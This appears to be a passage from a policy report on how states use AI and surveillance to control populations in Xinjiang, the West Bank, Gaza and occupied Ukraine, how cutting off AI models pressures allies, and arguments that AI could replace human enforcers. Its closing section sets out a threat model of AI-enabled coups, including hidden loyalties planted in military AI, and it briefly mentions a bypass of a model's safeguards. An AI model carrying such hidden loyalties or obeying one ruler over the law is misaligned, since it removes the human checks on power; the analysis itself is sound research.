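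The region's recent accounts reveal little more. The Xinjiang Department of Finance's annual budget report, *关于 2025 年自治区预算执行情况和 2026 年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026), lists spending on education, health, transport and other areas, but gives no total for public security. It names social stability among the areas where spending needs are rising and hard to cut, and says much the same of staff outside the permanent payroll, a category that usually includes assistant police. The 2025 accounts of the Xinjiang Public Security Department, the regional police headquarters, *2025年度部门决算公开说明*, show a total income of about 1.58 billion yuan and state that the department's functions and structure are not public. Counties and prefectures do most of the security spending, so this figure is a small part of the total.

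In 2025 Xinjiang spent 661.8 billion yuan and received 398.5 billion from the central government, equal to about 60 per cent of its spending. In July 2026 the region's finance director reported a final subsidy figure of 398.9 billion (Liu (2026), *关于 2025 年自治区本级决算（草案）的报告*), 0.7 per cent less than in 2024, mainly because some bond money had moved to a different account. Xinhua's *China central government allocates more than 4 trillion yuan to Xinjiang* (2025) gives a higher figure for 2024, nearly 543.5 billion, perhaps because it also counts money for the Production and Construction Corps.

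The subsidy pays for schools and roads as well as police, and on either figure it is at most about 2 per cent of China's public spending. The budget report warns that central transfers cannot easily keep growing, but that is far from the point at which a ruler would rather leave. China also wants Xinjiang's land, oil and trade routes, and its leaders regard losing any territory as a threat to their rule.

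### Uyghur police and what resistance remains

The Chinese state recruited many of its police in Xinjiang from the Uyghur population they were to monitor. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83 per cent of the new assistant police were Uyghurs, although Zenz notes that the sample is not representative. The jobs paid about as much as in the rest of Xinjiang, even though incomes in Kashgar were 39 per cent below the regional average. Some recruits also hoped that a police job would protect them from persecution. In *Securitizing Xinjiang*, Zenz and Leibold (2019) describe the employment itself as a way of keeping the region stable.

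Surveillance and threats also made it hard for these intermediaries to change sides. The app recorded where officials were when they filed a report and scored them on their tasks. As part of the campaign it served, the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal. According to several of Zenz's sources, minority officers who tried to resign were threatened with the camps. An academic who visited in 2018 saw Uyghur officers patrolling without firearms. If they had refused orders, the state would have lost checkpoint staff but no armed units, and it could have flown in replacements. After the 2009 riots, it had brought in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from across China.

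Zenz and Leibold acknowledge that known violent attacks have subsided since the build-up, but warn that such heavy policing risks alienating both minorities and Han Chinese. In November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people by the official count, crowds marched on government buildings to demand an end to Covid restrictions. Within a day or so officials promised to ease the lockdown, and the protests spread to cities across China. Most of the marchers in Urumqi were Han. Uyghurs largely stayed at home. They had at least as much reason to be angry, since the victims were Uyghurs, but far more to fear. Surveillance did not prevent a sudden protest in the most watched city in China, but the protesters were mostly people who had not learned to expect being sent to the camps.

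### Faces and phone calls in the West Bank

Israel's army identifies Palestinians in the West Bank mainly by their faces and identity numbers. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers had photographed thousands of people with a phone app called Blue Wolf, which matched each face to a military database and displayed a colour indicating whether to arrest the person, detain them or let them pass. Units competed to take the most photographs, and the winners received prizes.

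Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a system called Red Wolf, which uses fixed cameras at some checkpoints in Hebron. It compares each face with a database that contains only Palestinians and adds any face it does not recognise. A person without a record, or with an arrest order on file, cannot pass. A soldier still controls the turnstile, and soldiers trained the system by matching faces to identity cards. The army told the Post that such operations were part of fighting terrorism and improving Palestinians' quality of life, and declined to discuss its capabilities.

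The Israeli army has also tested automated force on a small scale. In 2022 it mounted remote-controlled turrets above a Hebron checkpoint and the al-Aroub refugee camp. Software helps each turret track a target, and an operator at a screen fires tear gas, stun grenades or sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it did not use live ammunition in the turrets. They let one soldier in a safe room do what would otherwise take several in the street, but that soldier can still refuse to fire.

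The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of a large share of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, with an internal goal of "a million calls an hour". The army denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it, and Microsoft later withdrew some services from the unit. Older wiretaps required someone to choose a suspect first, but stored recordings let an officer go back through what someone said before they became a suspect. Intelligence sources told the reporters that when officers wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, they searched the calls for a pretext.

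Israeli officials say surveillance in general is justified because it prevents attacks, and they have some evidence. After a wave of stabbings in 2015 and 2016 by individuals who belonged to no organisation, the security services began searching social media for people who resembled earlier attackers. The newspaper Haaretz reported in 2017 that the services had arrested about 400 Palestinians this way and passed a similar number of names to the Palestinian Authority, which governs the main West Bank towns and whose police questioned those people. The attacks declined, though other such waves have also faded. Nobody outside the services can check how many of the roughly 800 people would have attacked anyone.

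The handover of names shows how much Israel still relies on intermediaries. The Palestinian Authority has tens of thousands of security staff, who police towns that Israeli soldiers would otherwise have to patrol, and Israel can put pressure on it by withholding the taxes it collects on the Authority's behalf. Israeli intelligence also recruits individual informers. In 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 publicly refused to do further work on the occupied territories. They said the unit gathered details of Palestinians' sexuality, debts and illnesses, which could be used to blackmail them into informing. The army rejected their account. Their refusal is a rare case of defection by security personnel who run surveillance rather than carry guns, and the unit evidently replaced them.

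This surveillance has not let Israel withdraw soldiers from the West Bank. New armed groups formed in Jenin and Nablus in 2021 and 2022, some with large followings on social media, and the army roughly doubled the number of its battalions in the territory. In January 2025 it began a long operation in the refugee camps of the northern West Bank, sent in tanks for the first time in more than two decades, and displaced about 40,000 people by the UN's count. Surveillance could help the army find members of these groups, but it did not stop others from joining.

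### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

In Gaza the Israeli army used AI to choose whom and what to bomb. A system called the Gospel recommended buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

Lavender, which Unit 8200 developed, recommended people as targets. According to an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, it scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. Officers set the score above which a man became a target, and the list at one point had as many as 37,000 names. Another tool alerted officers when a target entered his home, and the air force then bombed it. Signs that raised a score included changing phones and addresses, which, as Sania and colleagues observe, people in a war do all the time.

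The dispute is about how analysts check a person's score before a strike. The Israeli army says analysts verify whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules, and it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Sania and colleagues, relying on the press investigations, report that the system had an error margin of 10 per cent and that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. If that margin applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army may since have stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this.

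If the investigations are right, the machine took over most of the judgement, while the people formally responsible for it all stayed in place. This matters for whether security forces defect, because an analyst with 20 seconds can hardly find a reason to refuse, and the pilot who drops the bomb never sees the file.

Israel's ability to find and strike targets has fallen well short of giving it control of Gaza. Israel called up about 360,000 reservists in October 2023 and tens of thousands again in September 2025 for another offensive on Gaza City. Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza and presumably the most wanted man there, survived for a year until an ordinary infantry patrol came across him by chance in October 2024. By the ceasefire of October 2025, the war had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry, which does not separate fighters from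 civilians. Within days of the ceasefire, Hamas police were back on the streets in the areas Israeli troops had left, but the troops stayed in about half of the territory. Israel had also armed Palestinian clans opposed to Hamas, so it too was looking for local people to govern.

### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Before the war, Israel relied on automation to keep Gaza closed with few soldiers. In 2021 it completed a barrier about 65 kilometres long, with an underground wall, sensors, radar and cameras, that cost about 3.5 billion shekels (over a billion dollars). Soldiers in distant control rooms could aim and fire machine guns mounted on towers along the barrier. This is probably the clearest case in any of the three places of a government using machines instead of troops.

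Hamas broke the system in a few hours. Under cover of rocket fire, its drones dropped explosives on the cameras, the gun towers and the masts that connected them to the control rooms. Fighters blew holes in the fence, and bulldozers widened them. Others overran the bases where the operators sat, including one at Nahal Oz, where they killed or abducted most of the young women who watched the cameras. The guns could not fire without an operator and a working connection. Several thousand attackers crossed, and only several hundred soldiers were guarding the border that morning, a Jewish holiday. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

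Israel already had much of the information. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan, including the use of drones against the guns, more than a year before the attack, and that officers had judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. The women at Nahal Oz had reported suspicious training near the fence for months. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios because it thought doing so was a waste of effort. In an inquiry published in 2025, the army admitted that it had failed to protect civilians and had badly misread Hamas's intentions. More sensors might not have helped, because officers did not believe the warnings they already had.

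The attack is a poor precedent for escaping foreign control. Hamas had governed Gaza for sixteen years, received money and weapons from Iran, and could train thousands of men in places where no Israeli soldier went. People under close policing, as in Kashgar or Hebron, could not have done that. The breach also did not bring independence, since Israel sent its army back in. It does show a weakness that a larger system of the same kind might share, because an enemy that can study a fixed installation for years needs to disable only the links that everything else depends on. A foreign power that has moved its soldiers elsewhere because the machines seemed sufficient will also be slow to bring them back.

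### Papers, phones and networks in occupied Ukraine

Russia's control of occupied Ukraine depends more on documents and searches than on AI. It begins with filtration, a screening that Russian forces imposed on people leaving or moving within captured areas. Officials photographed and fingerprinted them, copied data from their phones, and questioned them about their politics and any links to the Ukrainian army. Those who passed got a slip of paper that let them travel. Some who failed disappeared into detention. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab identified at least 21 filtration sites in the Donetsk region in August 2022. The next month, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that filtration was ordinary registration of refugees.

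Russia also uses identity documents to control daily life in occupied Ukraine. Residents increasingly needed a Russian passport to receive a pension or medical treatment, register property or keep a job. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister reported that 3.5 million passports had been issued in the four regions Russia claimed in 2022, and President Vladimir Putin ordered Ukrainians without valid Russian papers to regularise their status or leave by 10 September. Russia describes the passports as a right of its new citizens, but people who need the occupier's passport to see a doctor are hardly choosing a nationality. The requirement also gives the state a file on nearly everyone, including people who avoid politics.

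Russia also took control of the internet in occupied Ukraine by taking over existing networks. In the spring of 2022, providers in the Kherson region began routing their traffic through a company in Crimea to Russian networks, which blocked Ukrainian and Western sites and exposed users to Russia's legal interception system. Ukrainian officials said that armed men had forced technicians to make the change. New SIM cards required identity papers. In August 2025 Russia began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September new phones sold in Russia had to come with Max, a state-backed messaging service whose messages critics expect the security services to read.

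Soldiers and security officers at checkpoints search phones for Ukrainian news channels, photographs of troops and signs of recent deletion. As far as outsiders can tell, a person searches each phone and decides what happens next. Russia has more automated tools at home. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the police had used Sfera, the face-recognition system in Moscow's metro, to detain 141 people for protesting, and that they arrested past protesters before major holidays. There is much less evidence that such a system works across the occupied regions, where power cuts, damaged networks and Ukrainian strikes would make it hard to run.

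Russia uses many people to control occupied Ukraine, but nobody can separate their number from the number fighting the war. Putin has said that around 700,000 Russian troops are in the theatre, most of whom fight at the front. Behind them are the National Guard, the Federal Security Service, and police and officials transferred from Russian regions. Moscow also covers much of the occupied regions' budgets, and no published figure isolates the cost of surveillance.

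Russia has used local intermediaries where it could find them. Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson, and Yevhen Balytskyi, a former member of Ukraine's parliament, became heads of the occupation administrations in their regions. Many other officials refused to cooperate or fled, so Russia brought in replacements. Ukrainian agents and partisans have made the job more dangerous by killing a number of collaborators, often with bombs under their cars. Surveillance may help protect collaborators, but Russia still needs them.

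Open protest ended early in the occupation. Large crowds demonstrated in Kherson in March 2022, and Russian troops dispersed them with tear gas, stun grenades and gunfire and abducted organisers. Resistance since then has taken forms that phone searches do not easily detect. Members of the Yellow Ribbon movement leave ribbons and leaflets in public places. Atesh, a partisan network that began in Crimea, claimed to have sabotaged railways and military equipment throughout 2025, though outsiders can confirm only some of this. Tens of thousands of children were still taking online lessons from Ukrainian schools in 2024, at some risk to their parents.

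Residents also sent the positions of Russian units to the Ukrainian army, partly through a government chatbot. These reports helped the army strike Russian supply lines before it retook Kherson in November 2022. Phones were therefore useful to the resistance as well as to the occupier. But the city was freed because an army with Western weapons reached it from outside, and places just across the river are still occupied.

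### Whether machines replaced people

No government in the three places visibly needed fewer people to control the population after introducing the technology. Xinjiang needed more at first, because officials had to follow up each automatic alert and visit every household to collect data. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that officials could keep up the pace, but thought some of the collection might later become automatic. A ruler also pays most of the cost of buildings only once. A hegemon might therefore spend heavily on control for five years and then less for several decades. The evidence from Xinjiang is consistent with this but does not establish it.

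The number of people needed for the early effort limits who could attempt it. At Xinjiang's 2017 ratios, a foreign power that took control of 40 million people would need about 190,000 police and more than 300,000 home visitors. China could find that many for a neighbouring territory, but it would have more trouble finding half a million who spoke the language of a distant one. It would therefore have to hire locally and trust the people it hired. Technology made that safer in Xinjiang by exposing local officers to constant checks, but the state still depended on those officers to tell from a conversation whether a villager was lying.

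AI's contribution is hard to isolate because all three governments combined it with heavy conventional force. States also install the most surveillance where they already expect resistance and have soldiers. Attacks in Xinjiang fell just after the authorities introduced the platform, recruited police on an unprecedented scale and interned perhaps a million people, and any one of these might have been enough to reduce them. A fair test would need a similar population under similar force without the software, and none exists. The closest case is Xinjiang, where many checkpoints had disappeared by 2021 and violence did not visibly return. But the people most likely to organise violence were in prison, many on long sentences, so the case will be more informative after their release.

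Nearly all of this technology also predates the current generation of AI. The app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from 2017, and a clerk with enough time could have applied its rules. Language models could take over more of the work, because they can read or listen to everything and summarise it. The Guardian and its partners reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been training such a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about particular people. If the model works, a shortage of analysts who understand Arabic will no longer be the main limit on surveillance, and a foreign ruler will lose one of its oldest reasons to depend on local informers.

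## What happened when governments and institutions lost access to foreign technology

The systems in Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and occupied Ukraine control populations. A foreign power can also pressure a government by withdrawing technology the government relies on, and this has happened to several governments and institutions since 2025. None of them was fully subordinate to the supplier's government, but their cases show how quickly a cut-off does harm and how the target responds.

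### The Fable and Mythos shutdown, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its other models kept working.

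The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) lists two other suspected motives for the government's action. Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, and it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. None of these accounts describes Washington trying to extract anything from an ally. The episode is therefore good evidence that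 the United States can cut off its allies, but weak evidence that it would do so to make them obey.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also said in guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. Legion LegalTech, a customer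 with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the commerce secretary for his evidence for the shutdown, his criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter of 18 June 2026 from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo). An allied government would have needed the same answers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no standard process for judging the security claim behind such a shutdown or for choosing a proportionate remedy.

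American organisations regained access first. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of them, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, so the shutdown lasted about 18 days. Anthropic was then still negotiating to return Mythos to its foreign partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost that access within days.

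Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* points out that the shutdown did little damage because Fable had been public for only three days. Few organisations had built anything on it yet. Legion, however, alleged that the loss had seriously affected its business. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may not know how exposed they are, because some of their software switches to the newest model automatically.

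The episode left Washington with more power over Anthropic. The company promised government testers more early access to its models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. HSF Kramer notes that it also changed its privacy policy so that it can collect customers' nationality. This could let it obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, which would make the order much less harmful to the United States. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

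Foreign governments asked for access and talked about alternatives. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", in a statement carried by Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Britain spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, but an anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. The British minister who answered questions in the House of Lords would confirm only that the two governments were in touch. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big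 AI Models* (2026). No ally is known to have offered Washington a concession, and none had time to build a substitute.

### Three earlier cut-offs

| Case | Who cut off whom | How soon it hurt | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, March 2025 | The US government cut off a partner at war | Within days | Complied in part, later found other suppliers |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | US sanctions cost one official an American company's services | At once for him, little for the court | Substituted, and kept its arrest warrants |
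| Israel's Unit 8200, September 2025 | An American company cut off a foreign military unit | No visible harm | Substituted, apparently before the cut-off |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government cut off all foreign users | Hardly at all | Waited |

In early March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the United States suspended weapons deliveries to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence. Ukraine had used that intelligence to find targets for its long-range rockets and to get warning of incoming missiles. The satellite company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from images they had been getting through a US government programme. Russian troops advanced against the Ukrainian forces inside Russia during the pause, and within about two days of its end they retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there. The pause was probably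 only part of the reason, because Ukraine's position there had been getting worse for weeks.

On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both intelligence and weapons deliveries. This is the only one of the four cases in which a government changed its policy under pressure. But Ukraine had lost weapons and intelligence together, so nobody can tell what losing intelligence alone would have achieved. The concession also turned out to be small, because Russia did not accept the ceasefire.

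Ukraine then became less dependent. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was supplying two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and France's share may not include the intelligence that is hardest to replace, such as warning of missile launches, which depends on satellites that very few countries own.

The International Criminal Court lost much less. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. American companies risk penalties if they serve someone under sanctions. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected from its services, but said it had stayed in contact with the court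 throughout and had never suspended services to the court itself. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

The court did not withdraw the warrants. By the end of October it had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. Office software is far easier to replace than a frontier model, yet the decision came more than eight months after the sanctions.

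In the Israeli case, the party that depended on foreign technology was the one doing the surveillance. After press reports in August 2025 about Unit 8200's store of Palestinian phone calls, Microsoft reviewed its own business records and found evidence for parts of the story. Its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first articles and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so the withdrawal probably did little to limit the surveillance. Still, the case shows that an occupying power can depend on foreign companies whose staff and customers object to its actions. The United States and China, the most likely hegemons, are the least exposed to this kind of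 pressure because they have large cloud companies of their own.

How soon a cut-off hurt depended mostly on how much the target relied on the service day to day and whether it had a replacement ready. Ukraine used American intelligence constantly and could not replace it within a week, whereas almost nobody had used Fable long enough to depend on it. The June shutdown would have tested customers much more severely if Anthropic had also switched off the older models they had spent months building into their work.

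### How dependence could keep a rival out

Historically, rival sponsors gave subordinate peoples mostly arms, money and recognition. If a government runs its hospitals, tax offices and air defence on the hegemon's AI, a rival must also replace those models quickly enough to keep the state working. The hegemon can warn the government what it will lose by accepting the rival's help, without having to stop the rival's ships or bank transfers.

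Replacing a model takes longer than signing a new contract. Civil servants have checked the old model against their own cases, and programmers have written software that allows for its mistakes. They must redo much of this work because a replacement will make different mistakes, even if it has the same benchmark scores. Armed forces must also re-examine the security of any system that handles secrets.

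Suppose a hegemon threatens to cut off a government's AI models if it accepts a rival's help. With invented figures, if losing the models would cost the government 10 a month and replacing them would take 18 months, a cut-off would cost 180, so the government will turn down help worth 100. If it has a second supplier on standby and could switch in three months, the cost falls to 30 and it can accept. The calculation also changes if the hegemon is likely to repeat the threat, because the government pays for switching only once but may have to obey for decades.

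A supplier may also find out early that a customer is talking to a rival, because officials who use a model on foreign servers send their drafts, questions and code there. Anthropic kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. A government's ability to obtain such records depends on its laws. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. There is no public evidence that the US government has used AI customers' records to watch an ally's dealings with China, but the possibility may still make officials more careful about what they ask.

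The United States has restricted chips more than models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later begins to serve such companies. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, while the largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 chips.

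A Malaysian data centre that wants to rent this much capacity to a Chinese company must therefore ask Washington first. This requirement comes close to the ban on outside ties that defines a sphere of influence, although it covers only one kind of business. The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency behind it had previously advised that its controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law to change that.

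### Open-weight models and the supply of chips

A threat to withdraw a model is much weaker if the target can get an adequate one elsewhere. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the task. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best of them trailed by about three months on average. But in the simulated network intrusion of July 2026, Kimi K3 got little more than halfway, while the leading American models came close to finishing. On the much easier task of finding the flaws in Amazon's report, its predecessor K2.7 did as well as Fable, if Anthropic's tests are right.

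Many public services could manage with an open-weight model. A tax office that sorts letters or checks forms can probably use one a year behind the newest, but a cyber defence agency using the same model may be seriously exposed if its attackers have the newest one. A hegemon that wanted to coerce a government would therefore gain more by threatening to cut off its AI for cyber defence than its AI for routine administration.

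Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that uses them to escape American control may come to depend on China for the next version. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, warns against counting on companies to keep releasing their weights and argues that Europe needs several providers of its own. In the Lords debate of 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Lord Tarassenko advised against relying on Chinese models. He declared that he advises the Alan Turing Institute and proposed that it lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That budget could produce a useful model, but almost certainly not one close to Mythos.

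A free Chinese model is still an unusual form of rival sponsorship for a people or government that wants to leave a hegemon, because China does not need to know who downloads it and the hegemon cannot intercept it at a port. A client government could have a copy running on its own servers before its patron noticed. The download could replace another model, but it would not give the government an ally to deter an invasion or recognise a new state.

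Hardware is the tighter limit. The developer's instructions for the original Kimi K2, from July 2025, call for at least 16 high-end Nvidia chips. A single ministry could afford that, but a state that wanted AI throughout its public services would need thousands. Many countries can buy them without a US licence, though the November rule lets Washington extend the licence requirement to more countries, according to National Law Review. Chinese chips are less capable, and Chinese manufacturers have struggled to meet demand at home. The November rule concerns computing power for Chinese companies, so it does not appear to stop a government from running a Chinese model on chips it already owns. But a government in one of the five named countries would need American permission to buy more.

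Chips already in place are harder to take away than access to a hosted model. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. A government that stockpiles chips while relations are good could therefore run open-weight models for several years after relations break down, until the chips fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity. US legislators have proposed making exported chips report their location. This would make it easier to find out who was breaking the rules, but it would not disable the chips.

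### Choosing one supplier or several

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that middle powers should bind themselves to American suppliers because they are so far behind in AI. In his view, a country that spends its money on a weak national model ends up with worse AI and gains little bargaining power. If it instead buys American models, hosts American data centres and supplies parts the industry needs, American companies and officials have reasons to keep it connected. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute reached a similar conclusion after the June shutdown. He told the Science Media Center, in comments that The Decoder reported, that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data centre investment and credible trade threats.

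British policy is close to this. The minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", and most of the £1.6 billion she cited is for AI hardware. The model for this strategy is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few countries have a comparable company. Britain would have to develop a component that American companies could not do without, and keep them from learning to make it themselves.

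Chatham House recommends that middle powers cooperate more with each other to build AI with limited resources and prepare for shared crises. Researchers at the Brookings Institution have argued for managed interdependence, in which a country decides which parts of its AI supply it must control and spreads the rest among several partners. Both proposals accept that most states cannot become fully self-sufficient, but even these modest plans face practical obstacles. Jonas Geiping, another Tübingen researcher, told the Science Media Center that the French developer Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation.

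The June order is evidence against relying on American goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, and Britain still lost access along with everyone else. Its technology agreement with the United States was on hold at the time, as Key notes, so it had no working deal to invoke. A formal arrangement might protect access better. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that summer, and members of such a scheme would probably get their access back sooner than other countries. But Washington could also threaten to withdraw membership.

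For a government worried about subordination, the best option is probably to buy the American model and keep an open-weight one tested and ready on its own chips. This costs much less than training a frontier model, and it weakens the threat of a cut-off by shortening the time needed to switch. In the earlier example, the standby supplier reduced the cost of a cut-off from 180 to 30. The difficulty is political, because a finance ministry must pay every year for a system that the government hopes never to use. Such a system is easiest to build in quiet years, but that is also when its funding is easiest to cut.

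### What a cut-off costs the supplier

Withdrawing a model also hurts the country where it was made. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company couldn't sell it to any of them for 18 days. Foreign customers may now pay less for American models or sign shorter contracts. Froman warns that other countries may choose sovereignty even when the alternatives to American technology are worse, which would undermine the US goal of having allies build on it.

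These losses may restrain a hegemon less than they seem to, because the government makes the decision but the company loses the revenue. Anthropic objected publicly to the June order, but it complied within hours and did not go to court. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to suspend its European cloud services, but nobody has yet tested that promise. A court case would also take months, and the customer would be without the service from the first day.

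The incentive to diversify is a more serious problem for the hegemon, but diversification is slow. The European Union approved Galileo, its alternative to GPS, in 2002, and the system began offering services 14 years later, in 2016. Replacing a frontier model is probably more like building Galileo than like moving a court's email. A hegemon could win many concessions in that time. It could also slow diversification by making cut-offs rare and brief. An 18-day interruption may frighten governments but be too short to make them pay for an alternative.

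A hegemon may find it hardest to cut off the clients that depend on it most. If a client government polices its people with the hegemon's models, a cut-off would weaken its surveillance just as the dispute became public. Protesters might take advantage, and a government hostile to the hegemon could replace the disobedient one. The governments of Eastern Europe had bargaining power with Moscow for much the same reason. A hegemon could instead cut off a client's economic and defence systems but leave its police systems running, which would put pressure on the government without weakening its surveillance.

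## Arguments and tests about enforcement without human soldiers and officials

The systems of control in Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and occupied Ukraine all depend on people who could refuse to run them. Some researchers expect AI to end that dependence. Nobody can test the whole prediction, because the machines do not exist yet, but there is evidence on how much human refusal achieves today and on how reliably current AI systems follow instructions.

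### How machines could replace a ruler's helpers

Forethought makes the case most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote about seizures of power inside a state. The argument goes as follows:

1. Every ruler depends on many people. Soldiers and police supply force, officials carry out decisions, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both.
2. AI could eventually do all of this work, using robots where the work is physical.
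3. Governments and armies would adopt it, because their rivals are doing so and because leaders want subordinates who do not argue.
4. A leader or a small group could make the machines loyal to themselves.
5. A ruler with such machines could ignore refusals, protests and strikes, because nobody's cooperation would matter any longer.

History supports the claim that rulers depend on cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily, and that officials use their own judgement when applying the law.

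The claim that machines could do all the work is much more speculative. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. But no robot can yet do most of what a guard does. The Chinese police robots that Tokson describes follow a wanted person until officers arrive, knock suspects over or fire a net at them. A ruler might not need robots that can replace everyone, though. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

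Forethought describes several ways the machines could become loyal to one person. In the simplest, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A company executive could also plant a hidden loyalty in AI that later designs military systems, or someone could hack the machines after the army deploys them. Military AI today only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. If an army removed the operators and changed nothing else, it would also remove this legal check.

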